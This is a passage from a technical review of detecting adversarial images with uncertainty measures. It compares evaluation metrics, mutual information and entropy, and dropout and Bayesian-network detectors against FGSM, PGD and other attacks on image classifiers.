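Other papers count attacks as the positives and fix the detection rate instead. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022) reports the false positive rate at which a detector catches 95% of attacks. On CIFAR-10 images rotated and shifted to fool a network, two detectors had nearly the same AUROC, 0.885 and 0.880, but to catch 95% of the attacks, one had to flag 39% of the clean images and the other 58%.

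False positives matter most when attacks are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are adversarial, and a detector catches 90% of them with a false positive rate of 5%. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are real. Catching every attack would increase that share to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to 1% would increase it to 48%.

This problem doesn't show up on test sets that are half adversarial. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) proposes a detector for models that process both images and text, with a threshold meant to flag 2% of clean images. On test sets with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, about 98% of its alarms were correct. If 1% of inputs were adversarial and the detector flagged the same shares of clean and adversarial images as before, only about a third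 of its alarms would be correct.

Everett, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training*, argue that real systems often need a false positive rate of 1% or less. They trained ensembles of dropout networks on MNIST and tested whether mutual information could distinguish digits from random noise. Detection was strong at false positive rates down to about 1%, but below that the detection rate fell to about 10%. Such a drop barely changes AUROC because it affects so little of the curve.

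Everett and colleagues also measured the area under only the part of the ROC curve where the false positive rate is below 1%, rescaled so that chance is still 0.5 and perfection 1. Ensembles of five networks without dropout, trained partly on FGSM images, scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on seven of eight pairs of datasets. A score of 0.58 corresponds to an average detection rate of only about 16% over that range. Some methods did much better, and dropout ensembles scored 1.00 at distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from noise. All these inputs were unfamiliar rather than adversarial, so the results don't establish how often a detector with a good AUROC misses most attacks at low false positive rates.

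### Average selective accuracy

To compute average selective accuracy, Feng and colleagues reject the most uncertain images first, measure the network's classification accuracy on the rest, and average it over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Half of their test images are clean and half are adversarial.

The score is easier to interpret in a simple case where the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attack succeeds, so accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects all the adversarial images first, so accuracy reaches 100% at a rejection rate of 50% and stays there. If accuracy climbed in a straight line, it would average 75% over the first half of the range and 100% over the second, or 87.5% overall. Random rejection leaves the mixture unchanged, so accuracy averages 50%. If the detector rejects every clean image first, accuracy falls to zero by the halfway point,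 and the straight-line average is 12.5%.

Feng and colleagues give these three reference values, but the true curve isn't straight. After rejecting a share r of the images, a perfect detector keeps 1 − r, of which 0.5 are correct. Accuracy is therefore 0.5/(1 − r), which at a rejection rate of 25% is 67% instead of 75%. The exact average is

½ + ∫₀^½ 0.5/(1 − r) dr = ½ + ½ ln 2 ≈ 84.7%

| Detector | Accuracy up to 50% rejection | Accuracy after that | Straight-line average | Exact average |
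|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | rises from 50% to 100% | 100% | 87.5% | 84.7% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rejects clean images first | falls from 50% to 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.3% |

A formula in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) confirms the exact ceiling. For a classifier with overall error e, the lowest possible average error is e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is 15.3% when e is 0.5. The results of Feng and colleagues (2024) also fit the exact values. When they replaced the adversarial images with pictures from another dataset, all of which count as errors, scores ranged from about 15% to 84%. A score of 15% therefore means almost complete failure, even though it is slightly above the stated minimum of 12.5%.

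*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the corresponding average error as the error to expect if the share of images to keep is picked uniformly at random. Few systems would pick it that way, since rejecting 90% of images would be as likely as rejecting 5%.

The average also gives confident errors more weight, because they are rejected last. According to *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025), an error's weight is −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with lower confidence. An error at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, while one more confident than 99% of inputs has a weight of 4.6. Attacks that produce very confident mistakes therefore lower the score most.

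Unlike AUROC, average selective accuracy depends on both how well the network classifies and how well it detects. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) counts this as an advantage when models differ in accuracy, because AUROC can then give a misleading comparison of how well their uncertainty separates right from wrong predictions.

The score also depends on the network's accuracy, which is a drawback for judging detection alone. One MNIST network that Feng and colleagues trained with function-space variational inference scored 88.5% under FGSM, above the supposed maximum of 87.5%. It still classified 42% of the attacked images correctly, so its accuracy on clean and attacked images combined was about 71% before it rejected anything, and a perfect detector would have scored about 95%. Geifman and colleagues avoid this problem by taking the average error and subtracting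 the lowest value that the network's accuracy allows.

### When the score is worse than chance

An AUROC below 0.5 means the model's uncertainty tends to be lower on adversarial images than on clean ones. In 2018, Smith and Gal recorded an AUROC of 0.07 for the predictive entropy of a dropout network on pictures of cats and dogs, attacked with the basic iterative method (BIM). The adversarial image had the higher entropy in only about 7 of every 100 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image. Feng and colleagues later found errors in the experiment's code, so the exact value is unreliable.

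Reversing the score would turn 0.07 into 0.93, but only for attacks that lower uncertainty. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), a CIFAR-10 detector that used only dropout uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.973 when trained and tested on a version of BIM that always takes 50 steps. A detector trained on single-step images scored 0.027 on the same attack. These values add up to 1, as they would if one detector had learned to flag low uncertainty and the other high uncertainty.

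An attacker who knows whether a detector flags high or low uncertainty can aim for the opposite. Granese and colleagues illustrated this on a synthetic two-class dataset. An ordinary attack pushed points well into the wrong class's region, while one with a different objective moved them to where the classifier was least certain. When detectors trained on one kind of attack were tested on the other, accuracy fell from 71% to 62% in one case and from 87% to 63% in the other. A detector could flag both unusually high and unusually low uncertainty, but it would then wrongly reject the hardest and easiest clean images, and an attacker could still aim for a value in between.

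### Which images go into the test

If an attack doesn't change the prediction, the altered image isn't an adversarial example, but researchers sometimes include it when scoring a detector. Smith and Gal reported results both ways. A single-step attack with a budget of 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale changed the dropout network's prediction only 56% of the time. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.557 on all the altered images but 0.497, about chance, on the successful ones. BIM succeeded 90% of the time, so excluding its failures only raised the AUROC from 0.728 to 0.733.

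Researchers also decide whether to keep clean images that the network misclassifies. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces* removed them, discarding about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test images but less than 1% of MNIST's. A network's uncertainty is often high on images it misclassifies, so removing them tends to reduce false positives, more so on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. A deployed system can't remove them because it doesn't have the correct labels.

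Some tests add noisy images to the clean ones, since a detector shouldn't flag harmless noise. If half the non-adversarial images are noisy, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROC for adversarial against clean images and the AUROC for adversarial against noisy images. A detector with 0.60 on clean images and 0.90 on noisy ones would score 0.75 overall, which overstates how well it distinguishes adversarial images from clean ones.

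Among the errors Feng and colleagues found in Smith and Gal's code was one in how it made the noisy images for the test. The code cut off pixel values at 1 on a scale that runs to 255, which left the noisy images nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty. Adversarial images looked unusually uncertain by comparison. The code also processed clean, noisy and adversarial images separately while batch normalisation was still using each batch's own averages, so the detector could have picked up differences between batches rather than between images.

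A detector can also score images in groups. *USAD* (2026) tests groups of 10 to 50, and in its main comparison every image in a suspect group is adversarial. With groups of 50, it detected essentially every attack at budgets of 4/255 or more. Grouping can make a weak detector look strong. If the scores are independent and follow normal distributions of equal width, averaging them over 50 images raises the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.96. Group results aren't comparable with single-image scores, and they don't apply to an attacker who sends one altered image among many clean ones.

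### Whether the detector has seen the attack

Many detectors train on adversarial examples, and they often score highest when the test uses the same attack. In the 2026 study of image-and-text models, a simple detector based on the model's internal features caught 87% of the examples from one attack when trained on that attack, but only 4% when trained on an older attack. The threshold can also fail on new data. The same kind of detector, set up on medical images, flagged essentially every clean photograph in another dataset.

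Granese and colleagues tested some detectors that learn from adversarial examples and others that need only clean images. They trained the first kind on PGD images with a single small perturbation budget, then tested every detector on many attacks. They also attacked each image with four different objectives and counted a success only if the detector caught every version that fooled the classifier. One detector trained on PGD images combined dropout uncertainty with the density of the network's features. Under one family of CIFAR-10 attacks, its average AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.74 when each objective was scored separately, but 0.51 when the detector had to catch every version that fooled the classifier.

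The same combination had scored much higher in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces*, where its AUROC on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.70 to 0.99 across five attacks. In that paper, the detector was trained on each attack before the test. Its AUROC averaged only 0.53 over the attack families that Granese and colleagues used in 2022. The networks and attack strengths also differed, so the change of protocol may explain only part of the drop.

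## Which uncertainty measure separates adversarial from clean images best?

No measure is best against every attack. Schweighofer and colleagues compared a family of uncertainty measures and found that those based on entropy did best against FGSM, while those based on disagreement between models did best against PGD. Earlier, in 2018, Smith and Gal argued that detectors should use mutual information. Part of their argument still holds, but the experiment that seemed to confirm it used faulty code.

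### The argument for mutual information

By 2018 several groups had built detectors from dropout networks, each with its own uncertainty measure. Li and Gal used expected entropy, for example, while Feinman and colleagues used the variance of the predictions. Smith and Gal asked which measure fits the off-surface hypothesis, the idea that an attack moves an image into a region where no training data constrains the network.

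Predictive entropy and mutual information should both rise in such a region. But entropy is also high for ambiguous natural images, so a detector based on entropy will flag them as adversarial. Mutual information stays low for these images. Smith and Gal suspect that the problem went unnoticed in earlier studies because the tests included too few ambiguous images.

Most attacks lower entropy, which also makes mutual information less useful for detection. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so an image with high mutual information must also have high entropy. Strong disagreement therefore raises both scores, and the advantage of mutual information should be fewer false alarms.

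### How softmax variance relates to mutual information

Softmax variance had worked fairly well in earlier detectors without much theory behind it. Smith and Gal explain this by deriving it from mutual information, which for T sampled models is

I = Σ_c [(1/T) Σₜ p_tc ln p_tc − p̄_c ln p̄_c]

The logarithm has the series ln p = (p − 1) − (p − 1)²/2 + …, and keeping only its first term gives

I ≈ Σ_c [(1/T) Σₜ p_tc(p_tc − 1) − p̄_c(p̄_c − 1)]

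The average of p_tc over the models is p̄_c, so the terms without squares cancel:

I ≈ Σ_c [(1/T) Σₜ p_tc² − p̄_c²]

The expression in brackets is the variance of class c's probability across the models, so the sum equals C · V, the number of classes times the softmax variance.

This series is accurate only for probabilities near 1, and a confident prediction also contains probabilities near 0. When the models differ only slightly, a closer approximation is

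I ≈ ½ Σ_c Var_c / p̄_c

where Var_c is the variance for class c. Dividing by p̄_c gives more weight to disagreement about improbable classes, which softmax variance ignores. The two scores can therefore rank images differently:

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Softmax variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.0100 | 0.020 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.89, 0.11) | 0.0025 | 0.026 |

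Attacks tend to produce confident predictions like those in the second row, so a detector may work less well if it uses the variance. Smith and Gal's test on photographs compared only entropy and mutual information, so it doesn't show whether this is the case.

### Digits halfway between two classes

To test the argument about ambiguous images, Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits in two ways. The first averages the pixel values, which produces something like a double exposure that doesn't resemble handwriting. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. Averaging two codes and decoding the result gives a plausible digit partway between the originals, which Smith and Gal assume stays close to the surface that real digits lie on.

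Entropy rose along both kinds of blend wherever the class was ambiguous, so it didn't distinguish them. Mutual information stayed roughly constant for the decoded digits but peaked clearly for the double exposures. The same difference appeared at the halfway points of 3,000 random pairs from different classes.

This supports the claim that mutual information is insensitive to ambiguity, but none of the images was adversarial, because the blends were not optimised to fool the network. A halfway blend can also change a pixel by 0.5, more than the usual MNIST perturbation limit of 0.3.

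Smith and Gal also mapped where a dropout network is uncertain. They trained an autoencoder that compresses each image to two numbers, so that every point on a plane decodes into an image, and ran the decoded images through the network. Near the training digits, mutual information was low even on the boundaries between classes, where entropy was high, which matched the argument.

Farther out, large areas with no training data had low mutual information but high entropy. A detector based on mutual information would miss images there that one based on entropy would catch. In the "holes" that Smith and Gal describe, the network was confident about nonsense images, so neither score would flag them.

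They blame the holes on dropout's crude approximation to the posterior. Variational methods, including dropout, heavily penalise weight settings with low posterior probability, so they tend to fit one solution closely and miss others. Combining dropout networks from different random starts closes some of the holes, but the combination matches the true posterior only if its solutions are about equally probable and training finds each equally often. The map covers only two dimensions of a 784-dimensional space, so it can't show how common holes are around a real digit.

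### The cats-and-dogs test

Smith and Gal's main evidence came from larger photographs. They took a residual network trained on ImageNet, replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new classifier, and trained these to tell cats from dogs. Each uncertainty estimate used 20 passes. Dropout affected only the new part, so the earlier layers produced the same features on every pass.

The detector had to distinguish adversarial pictures from a mixture of clean and noisy ones. Two of the attacks took many steps: BIM and a version of it with momentum, which carries over part of the previous steps' direction. The third took a single step. These are the AUROCs from 2018, with budgets on the 0–255 pixel scale:

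| Attack | Budget | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, dropout on | Mutual information, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 |
| BIM | 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| Momentum | 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 |
| Momentum | 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 |
| Single-step | 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 |
| Single-step | 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 |

Mutual information was the only score above chance against the multi-step attacks. Smith and Gal concluded that many natural images were ambiguous to the network, which gave entropy a high false positive rate. They also concluded that the network was more confident about adversarial images than about real ones.

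They also concluded that dropout makes a network harder to attack, but their own attacks succeeded more often with dropout on. BIM with a budget of 5 changed 90% of predictions with dropout on and 76% with it off.

### Three faults in the code

In 2024 Feng and colleagues found three faults in the published code. To keep dropout on, the program put the whole network in training mode, so batch normalisation used separate averages for the clean, noisy and adversarial images. A clipping error also erased most of the noisy images' content and gave them very low mutual information, which made the detector look good. Correcting only the batch normalisation strengthened this effect.

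The noisy pictures could raise the overall AUROC considerably. Suppose they made up half of the non-adversarial set and nearly all had lower mutual information than the adversarial pictures. An overall AUROC of 0.728 would then imply roughly 0.46 for adversarial against clean pictures, slightly worse than chance.

The noisy pictures may also have lowered entropy's AUROC. With the same half-and-half mixture, an overall AUROC of 0.071 means that an adversarial picture had higher entropy than a noisy one in at most 14% of pairs. That would happen if every pass gave a noisy picture nearly the same uncertain prediction, producing high entropy but almost no disagreement between passes. The fault would then have raised mutual information's score and lowered entropy's, exaggerating the gap between them.

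The third fault weakened the attacks. The network already ended in a softmax, but the attack software was designed to take logits and applied softmax again. A second softmax turns (0.99, 0.01) into about (0.73, 0.27), so the loss used by the attack barely changed with the network's confidence. With two classes, the second softmax doesn't change the sign of the gradient, which is all these attacks use, so the harm should come mainly from gradients so small that the computer rounds them to zero.

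Feng and colleagues corrected all three faults and repeated the test with a budget of 10/255. They rejected the most uncertain images first and measured accuracy on the rest, which should rise as more are rejected if the detector works. Accuracy stayed roughly flat under a ten-step attack and fell under a 40-step attack. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. Another attack, which also lowered the network's uncertainty, cut the network's accuracy on adversarial images to 2% and defeated the detector.

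This removes the main experimental support for mutual information, although it doesn't show exactly how well the corrected detector separates the pictures. Feng and colleagues didn't compute a new AUROC, because they consider it incomparable with their accuracy measure. Their result also concerns one network whose sampled models differ only in the last layer. In their own experiments, they also found no advantage for epistemic uncertainty and used total uncertainty. Their criticism doesn't apply to the MNIST blends.

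### A family of measures

Schweighofer and colleagues derive many uncertainty measures from one starting point. They define a prediction's total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities p and the true probabilities q:

CE(p, q) = −Σ_c p_c ln q_c = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy H(p) is the aleatoric part, and the KL divergence is the epistemic part. Since q is unknown, a practical measure needs a substitute for it. The measure also has to specify whether the prediction p comes from one chosen network, the average of all the networks, or each sampled network in turn.

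The substitute for q can be the averaged prediction, each sampled network in turn, or one other network. With three options for p, that makes nine combinations, and this table shows the six that don't use one other network as the truth. p_1 is the chosen network's prediction, p_t is the prediction of sampled network t, and p̄ is the averaged prediction.

| Model that predicts | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part, against the average | Epistemic part, against each network |
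|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen network | H(p_1) | KL(p_1 ‖ p̄) | average of KL(p_1 ‖ p_t) |
| The average | predictive entropy | 0 | average of KL(p̄ ‖ p_t) |
| Each network in turn | expected entropy | mutual information | average KL over all pairs |

Predictive entropy usually measures total uncertainty, but here it is the aleatoric part when the average makes the prediction. Whether a score counts as "aleatoric" or "total" therefore depends partly on which model the system uses. The average KL over all pairs of networks equals mutual information plus the average KL from p̄ to each network, and these three scores rank images similarly.

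### Different winners against FGSM and PGD

In the 2025 version of their paper, Schweighofer and colleagues tested these measures on ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks. They trained separate ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and Tiny ImageNet resized to 32 × 32 pixels. For each ensemble, they attacked a single network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. They kept only the clean images that this network classified correctly and the adversarial images that fooled it.

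| Attack | Assumption about adversarial images | Best measures | Weak measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | more uncertain | predictive entropy, expected entropy and the related totals | epistemic measures |
| PGD | more uncertain | epistemic measures | the attacked network's own entropy, worse than chance |
| PGD | less uncertain | the attacked network's own entropy | |

FGSM raised the entropy of the attacked network's prediction, and that of the averaged prediction even more. PGD lowered the attacked network's entropy because its many steps made the wrong class more probable, but it slightly raised the entropy of the averaged prediction.

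A two-class example shows why disagreement can then be the better signal. Suppose PGD makes one of ten networks 99% sure of the wrong class, while the other nine still give the right class 95%. Predictive entropy is 0.41 and mutual information is 0.23. For an ambiguous clean image on which all ten networks predict (0.8, 0.2), predictive entropy is 0.50 and mutual information is 0. Ranking by entropy would therefore make the clean image look more suspicious than the adversarial one, while ranking by mutual information would order them correctly. If a weaker attack instead left all ten networks unsure, entropy would rise without any disagreement, which might explain the FGSM result.

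The PGD result therefore depends on having nine networks that the attacker didn't target. Schweighofer and colleagues expect attacks on the average to give similar results, because adversarial examples often transfer between similar networks. But if the examples transferred completely, all ten networks would agree on the wrong class, leaving little disagreement to measure. That the epistemic measures succeeded suggests transfer was only partial, and an attack on the average would tend to reduce the disagreement that remains.

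The reversed test flags images for which the attacked network's entropy is unusually low, since PGD makes the network overconfident. Schweighofer and colleagues don't regard the test as a defence. It relies on knowing that the attack has this effect, and they point out that an attacker could require the altered image to have about the same entropy as the original. The test would also fail against their FGSM images, whose entropy was higher than normal.

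The choice of measure mattered much less for detecting ordinary mistakes. When up to half of the clean test images from the four datasets were rejected, the ensemble's average accuracy on the rest was 90.2% with predictive entropy, 90.1% with either expected entropy or mutual information, and 83.0% with random rejection.

Epistemic measures also did worse than expected at recognising images from other datasets, although researchers often recommend them for this task. An epistemic measure ranked first in only one of 16 dataset pairs. Epistemic measures did better than entropy on CIFAR-10 images with moderate corruption, such as blur or noise, but not at the highest severity. So the off-surface hypothesis doesn't reliably predict which measure will respond most to an unusual image.

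### How separate are the epistemic and aleatoric estimates?

Mutual information can be better than entropy only if it captures something that entropy doesn't. The 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues raised doubts about whether it does, since the two parts of the usual decomposition ranked ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images in nearly the same order for almost every method. Another decomposition gave similar results, and artificially adding epistemic uncertainty to the data didn't reduce the correlation much.

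Mucsányi and colleagues suggest taking the two estimates from different methods instead. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis distance in a network's features and the uncertainty of an ordinary network had a rank correlation of only 0.15. The Mahalanobis method was also the best at recognising corrupted images, but it had been trained on images corrupted at the same severity, and its lead disappeared at the next severity level. Mucsányi and colleagues didn't test either estimate on adversarial images.

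A high correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty isn't necessarily a failure, according to Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*. They measure true epistemic uncertainty by regret, the extra loss a network incurs compared with a predictor that knows the true label probabilities. They estimated those probabilities for CIFAR-10 from about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 test images. The true aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87, because networks make many of their errors on images that people also find ambiguous. Accurate estimates would therefore be correlated too.

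Even so, current methods may not separate the two parts well. Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on rejecting images to keep both total loss and regret low. On most of their datasets, total loss and regret ranked the images in a similar order, so separate estimates could add little. They could have helped on Pig and Treeversity#6, where the two rankings clearly differed. But for a typical method, the best weighted combination of its two estimates came only 4% closer to the optimum than its best single estimate on Pig, and 9% closer on Treeversity#6. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is random, the remaining gaps were 0.40 and 0.28.

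How well a method estimates regret is also a poor guide to how well it detects unusual images. On CIFAR-10, the fourteen methods' ranking by regret had a correlation of 0.18 with their ranking at detecting images from similar datasets, and 0.04 for very different ones. Paplhám and colleagues attribute this to the two tasks having different best possible scores. For detection, the best score is the ratio of an image's probability among unusual inputs to its probability among normal ones, which doesn't depend on the network's predictions.

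The same reasoning applies to a static attack, which produces its own distribution of altered images. FGSM and PGD produce different distributions, so their ideal detectors differ. An uncertainty measure works only to the extent that it happens to follow the ratio for a given attack, which is consistent with the best measure being different for FGSM and PGD.

Regret would be very high for a successful attack. If the averaged prediction in a two-class task assigns probability 0.99 to the wrong class, and people have no doubt about the right one, the regret is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. Mutual information is the Bayesian estimate of regret, but it cannot exceed 0.056 for that prediction.

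## Do dropout and Bayesian neural networks detect adversarial images?

Dropout and Bayesian neural networks often detect single-step attacks, but multi-step attacks usually defeat them. Several early studies reported promising results, partly because they used only FGSM or combined uncertainty with a second signal. In 2024, Feng and colleagues tested four Bayesian methods against 40-step PGD, and nearly all the networks were less uncertain about adversarial images than about clean ones. The exception was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on MNIST. Some detectors measure variation in a network's internal features instead of its predictions, and these have scored much higher, though mostly against static attacks.

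### Dropout variance with feature density

The detector in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) combines two scores. One is the softmax variance over 50 dropout passes. The other is a density, which measures how close an image's features lie to those of training images from the class that the network predicts:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) is the output of the network's last hidden layer, the xᵢ are training images of the predicted class, and σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution decreases with distance. A low density suggests the image doesn't resemble its predicted class. Feinman and colleagues expected density to detect images far from that class, and dropout variance to detect some close to it.

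They tested the detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Besides FGSM, they used a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that changes few pixels, and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which also changes few pixels, but by a large amount. They ran BIM in two ways, either stopping as soon as the prediction changed or continuing for a fixed number of steps well beyond that point.

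For each attack, the table gives the share of images whose variance rose, the share whose density fell, and the AUROC of the two scores combined.

| Attack | MNIST: variance rose | MNIST: density fell | MNIST: AUROC | CIFAR-10: variance rose | CIFAR-10: density fell | CIFAR-10: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 95.6% | 0.906 | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.722 |
| BIM, stops early | 99.2% | 98.0% | 0.972 | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.811 |
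| BIM, continues | 60.7% | 90.5% | 0.821 | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.954 |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 98.5% | 0.981 | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.915 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.5% | 98.4% | 0.979 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.922 |

The percentages compare each adversarial image with its own original. Detection is harder because the detector doesn't have the original and must use one threshold for all images. AUROC measures performance on that task, with both clean and noisy images as the negatives.

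When BIM kept altering CIFAR-10 images after the prediction had changed, dropout variance rose for only 4.0% of them, yet a logistic regression combining variance and density reached an AUROC of 0.954. Density must explain much of this, since it fell for 98.8% of the images. The regression was also trained on adversarial images, so it could have learned to treat low variance as a sign of an attack. The high AUROC therefore doesn't mean that the network was uncertain about these images.

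Across all attacks, Feinman and colleagues' combined score had an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.855 on CIFAR-10 and 0.902 on SVHN. Their ROC curves showed that it did better than either score alone. But Carlini and Wagner defeated the detector with an adaptive attack in the same year, and it did much worse under the stricter protocol that Granese and colleagues used in 2022.

### Evidence from single-step attacks

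Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four approximately Bayesian networks on MNIST, including one that used MC dropout and one that used Bayes by Backprop. They attacked the networks only with FGSM, adapted to increase the loss of the average of 100 sampled predictions.

Predictive entropy, mutual information and the variation ratio all rose with the perturbation budget. The variation ratio is the share of sampled predictions that differ from the most common one, so if 70 of 100 samples predict a 1, it is 0.30. These uncertainty scores also rose on FGSM images made with a separate, ordinary network, and those images fooled the Bayesian networks too. Rawat and colleagues concluded that such scores could support a detector, but they only plotted the increases and didn't measure an AUROC or detection rate. Their results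 therefore don't show how many clean images a detector would have to reject.

Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 produced much the same combinations of confidence and mutual information as adversarial perturbations with a budget of 0.5. Rawat and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks respond to adversarial images as they would to images lying away from the training data. It also suggests that a detector based on these scores would confuse attacks with harmless noise. The perturbations were also large, since a budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any digit into a uniform grey square.

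One of the four networks was also very confident about some kinds of pure noise. Smith and Gal later found similar "holes" in a dropout network.

Louizos and Welling (2017), in *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, tried to improve uncertainty estimates with a more flexible approximate posterior. Their method multiplies the means of the weights' normal distributions by random factors, and a learned transformation called a normalizing flow gives these factors a complicated joint distribution. This allows the posterior to have several peaks and the weights to depend on one another.

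On MNIST this worked as hoped. As the FGSM budget grew, the new network's accuracy dropped almost immediately to near chance, but its predictive entropy rose nearly to the maximum. MC dropout kept more of its accuracy but still gave the most probable class an average probability above 0.7.

The second test used five CIFAR-10 classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer. Every method, including the new one, was overconfident on adversarial images. Louizos and Welling suspected that the higher dimensionality of the photographs made adversarial examples harder to recognise. But the two tests also differed in how well the new network classified clean images. It misclassified 16% of the photographs and only 0.7% of the digits.

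### Variation inside the network

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *LiBRe*, measured how much the sampled models disagree about an image's features. If z_t is the list of features from sampled model t and z̄ is the average over T models, their score is

U(x) = (1/(T − 1)) Σₜ ‖z_t − z̄‖²

LiBRe starts from an ordinary trained network and makes 20 copies of its last few layers, which share the earlier layers. It then fine-tunes the copies for a few passes through the data. During this training, which uses no adversarial images, it adds uniform random noise to the images and pushes the copies' features for each noisy image apart, up to a set limit.

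Deng and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, faces and object detection in everyday scenes, rather than on small images. On ImageNet they used a budget of 16/255 and ran the multi-step attacks for 20 steps. The table gives AUROCs for four attacks, including the diverse inputs method (DIM), which randomly transforms the image during the attack to make the adversarial image more likely to fool other networks.

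| Network | Score | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | PGD | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | softmax variance | 0.759 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.752 |
| MC dropout | feature variance | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.628 |
| Variational inference | feature variance | 0.102 | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.298 |
| Variational inference, with noise training | feature variance | 0.986 | 0.943 | 0.999 | 0.992 |
| LiBRe | softmax variance | 0.708 | 0.107 | 0.361 | 0.650 |
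| LiBRe | feature variance | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

Under PGD, the same dropout network had an AUROC of 0.049 with one score and 1.000 with another. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to information that the final layers discard. PGD makes the class probabilities similar across samples, but its objective does not require the same of the features.

Noise training accounts for much of LiBRe's advantage. It raised ordinary variational inference's AUROC for detecting FGSM images from 0.102 to 0.986, so Bayesian inference alone wasn't enough. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that this training moves the network slightly away from the true posterior. LiBRe will probably also flag images with harmless noise of the same size, because it is trained to be highly uncertain about them. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed, from 76.13% for the original network to 76.19% for LiBRe.

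Li, Hsieh and colleagues (2021) propose another detector, BATer, in *Detecting Adversarial Examples with Bayesian Neural Network*. It runs an image through a variational network four times and collects all the output values of a hidden layer into a histogram. It compares this histogram with one from training images of the predicted class, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. A logistic regression then combines the distances from several layers into a score.

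The 2021 results cover MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 143-class subset of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels:

| Dataset | Attack | Budget | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 0.3 | 0.999 | 97.2% |
| MNIST | PGD | 0.3 | 0.989 | 73.3% |
| MNIST | Carlini and Wagner | no fixed limit | 0.999 | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | 0.08 | 0.995 | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.03 | 0.971 | 81.3% |
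| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and Wagner | no fixed limit | 0.980 | 60.6% |
| ImageNet subset | FGSM | 0.08 | 0.989 | 56.9% |
| ImageNet subset | PGD | 0.02 | 0.976 | 72.9% |
| ImageNet subset | Carlini and Wagner | no fixed limit | 0.941 | 14.6% |

These results are strong, but BATer used information about the attacks that a pure uncertainty score doesn't use. Li and colleagues trained its logistic regression on adversarial images and chose the layers separately for each attack. For CIFAR-10, they used layers near the end of the network against PGD and layers near the start against Carlini and Wagner's attack. The perturbation limit for FGSM on CIFAR-10 was also about two and a half times the usual 8/255, and larger perturbations tend to be easier to detect.

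Li and colleagues repeated the PGD test with an ordinary network of the same design to see whether the Bayesian network mattered. The AUROCs for the ten CIFAR-10 classes fell from between 0.92 and 1.00 to between 0.41 and 0.73, but on MNIST the ordinary network still scored between 0.87 and 0.97. Random weights therefore helped BATer greatly on CIFAR-10, though other methods did well without them. A detector for ordinary networks that tests how the logits respond to noise had an AUROC of 0.963 against the same CIFAR-10 attack, compared with 0.971 for BATer. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the logit detector caught 5.9% of attacks and BATer caught 81.3%. The feature density from Feinman and colleagues, used alone, had an AUROC of 0.791 and caught 1.8% of attacks at that rate.

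*Adversarial Examples Detection With Bayesian Neural Network* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) revised the work and added an attack on both the classifier and the detector. Against this attack, BATer's AUROC on 1,000 images per dataset was 0.801 for CIFAR-10 and 0.644 for MNIST. Targeting both made the attack less effective against the classifier, which still correctly labelled 11.2% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and 20.3% of the altered MNIST images.

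### Four Bayesian methods under PGD

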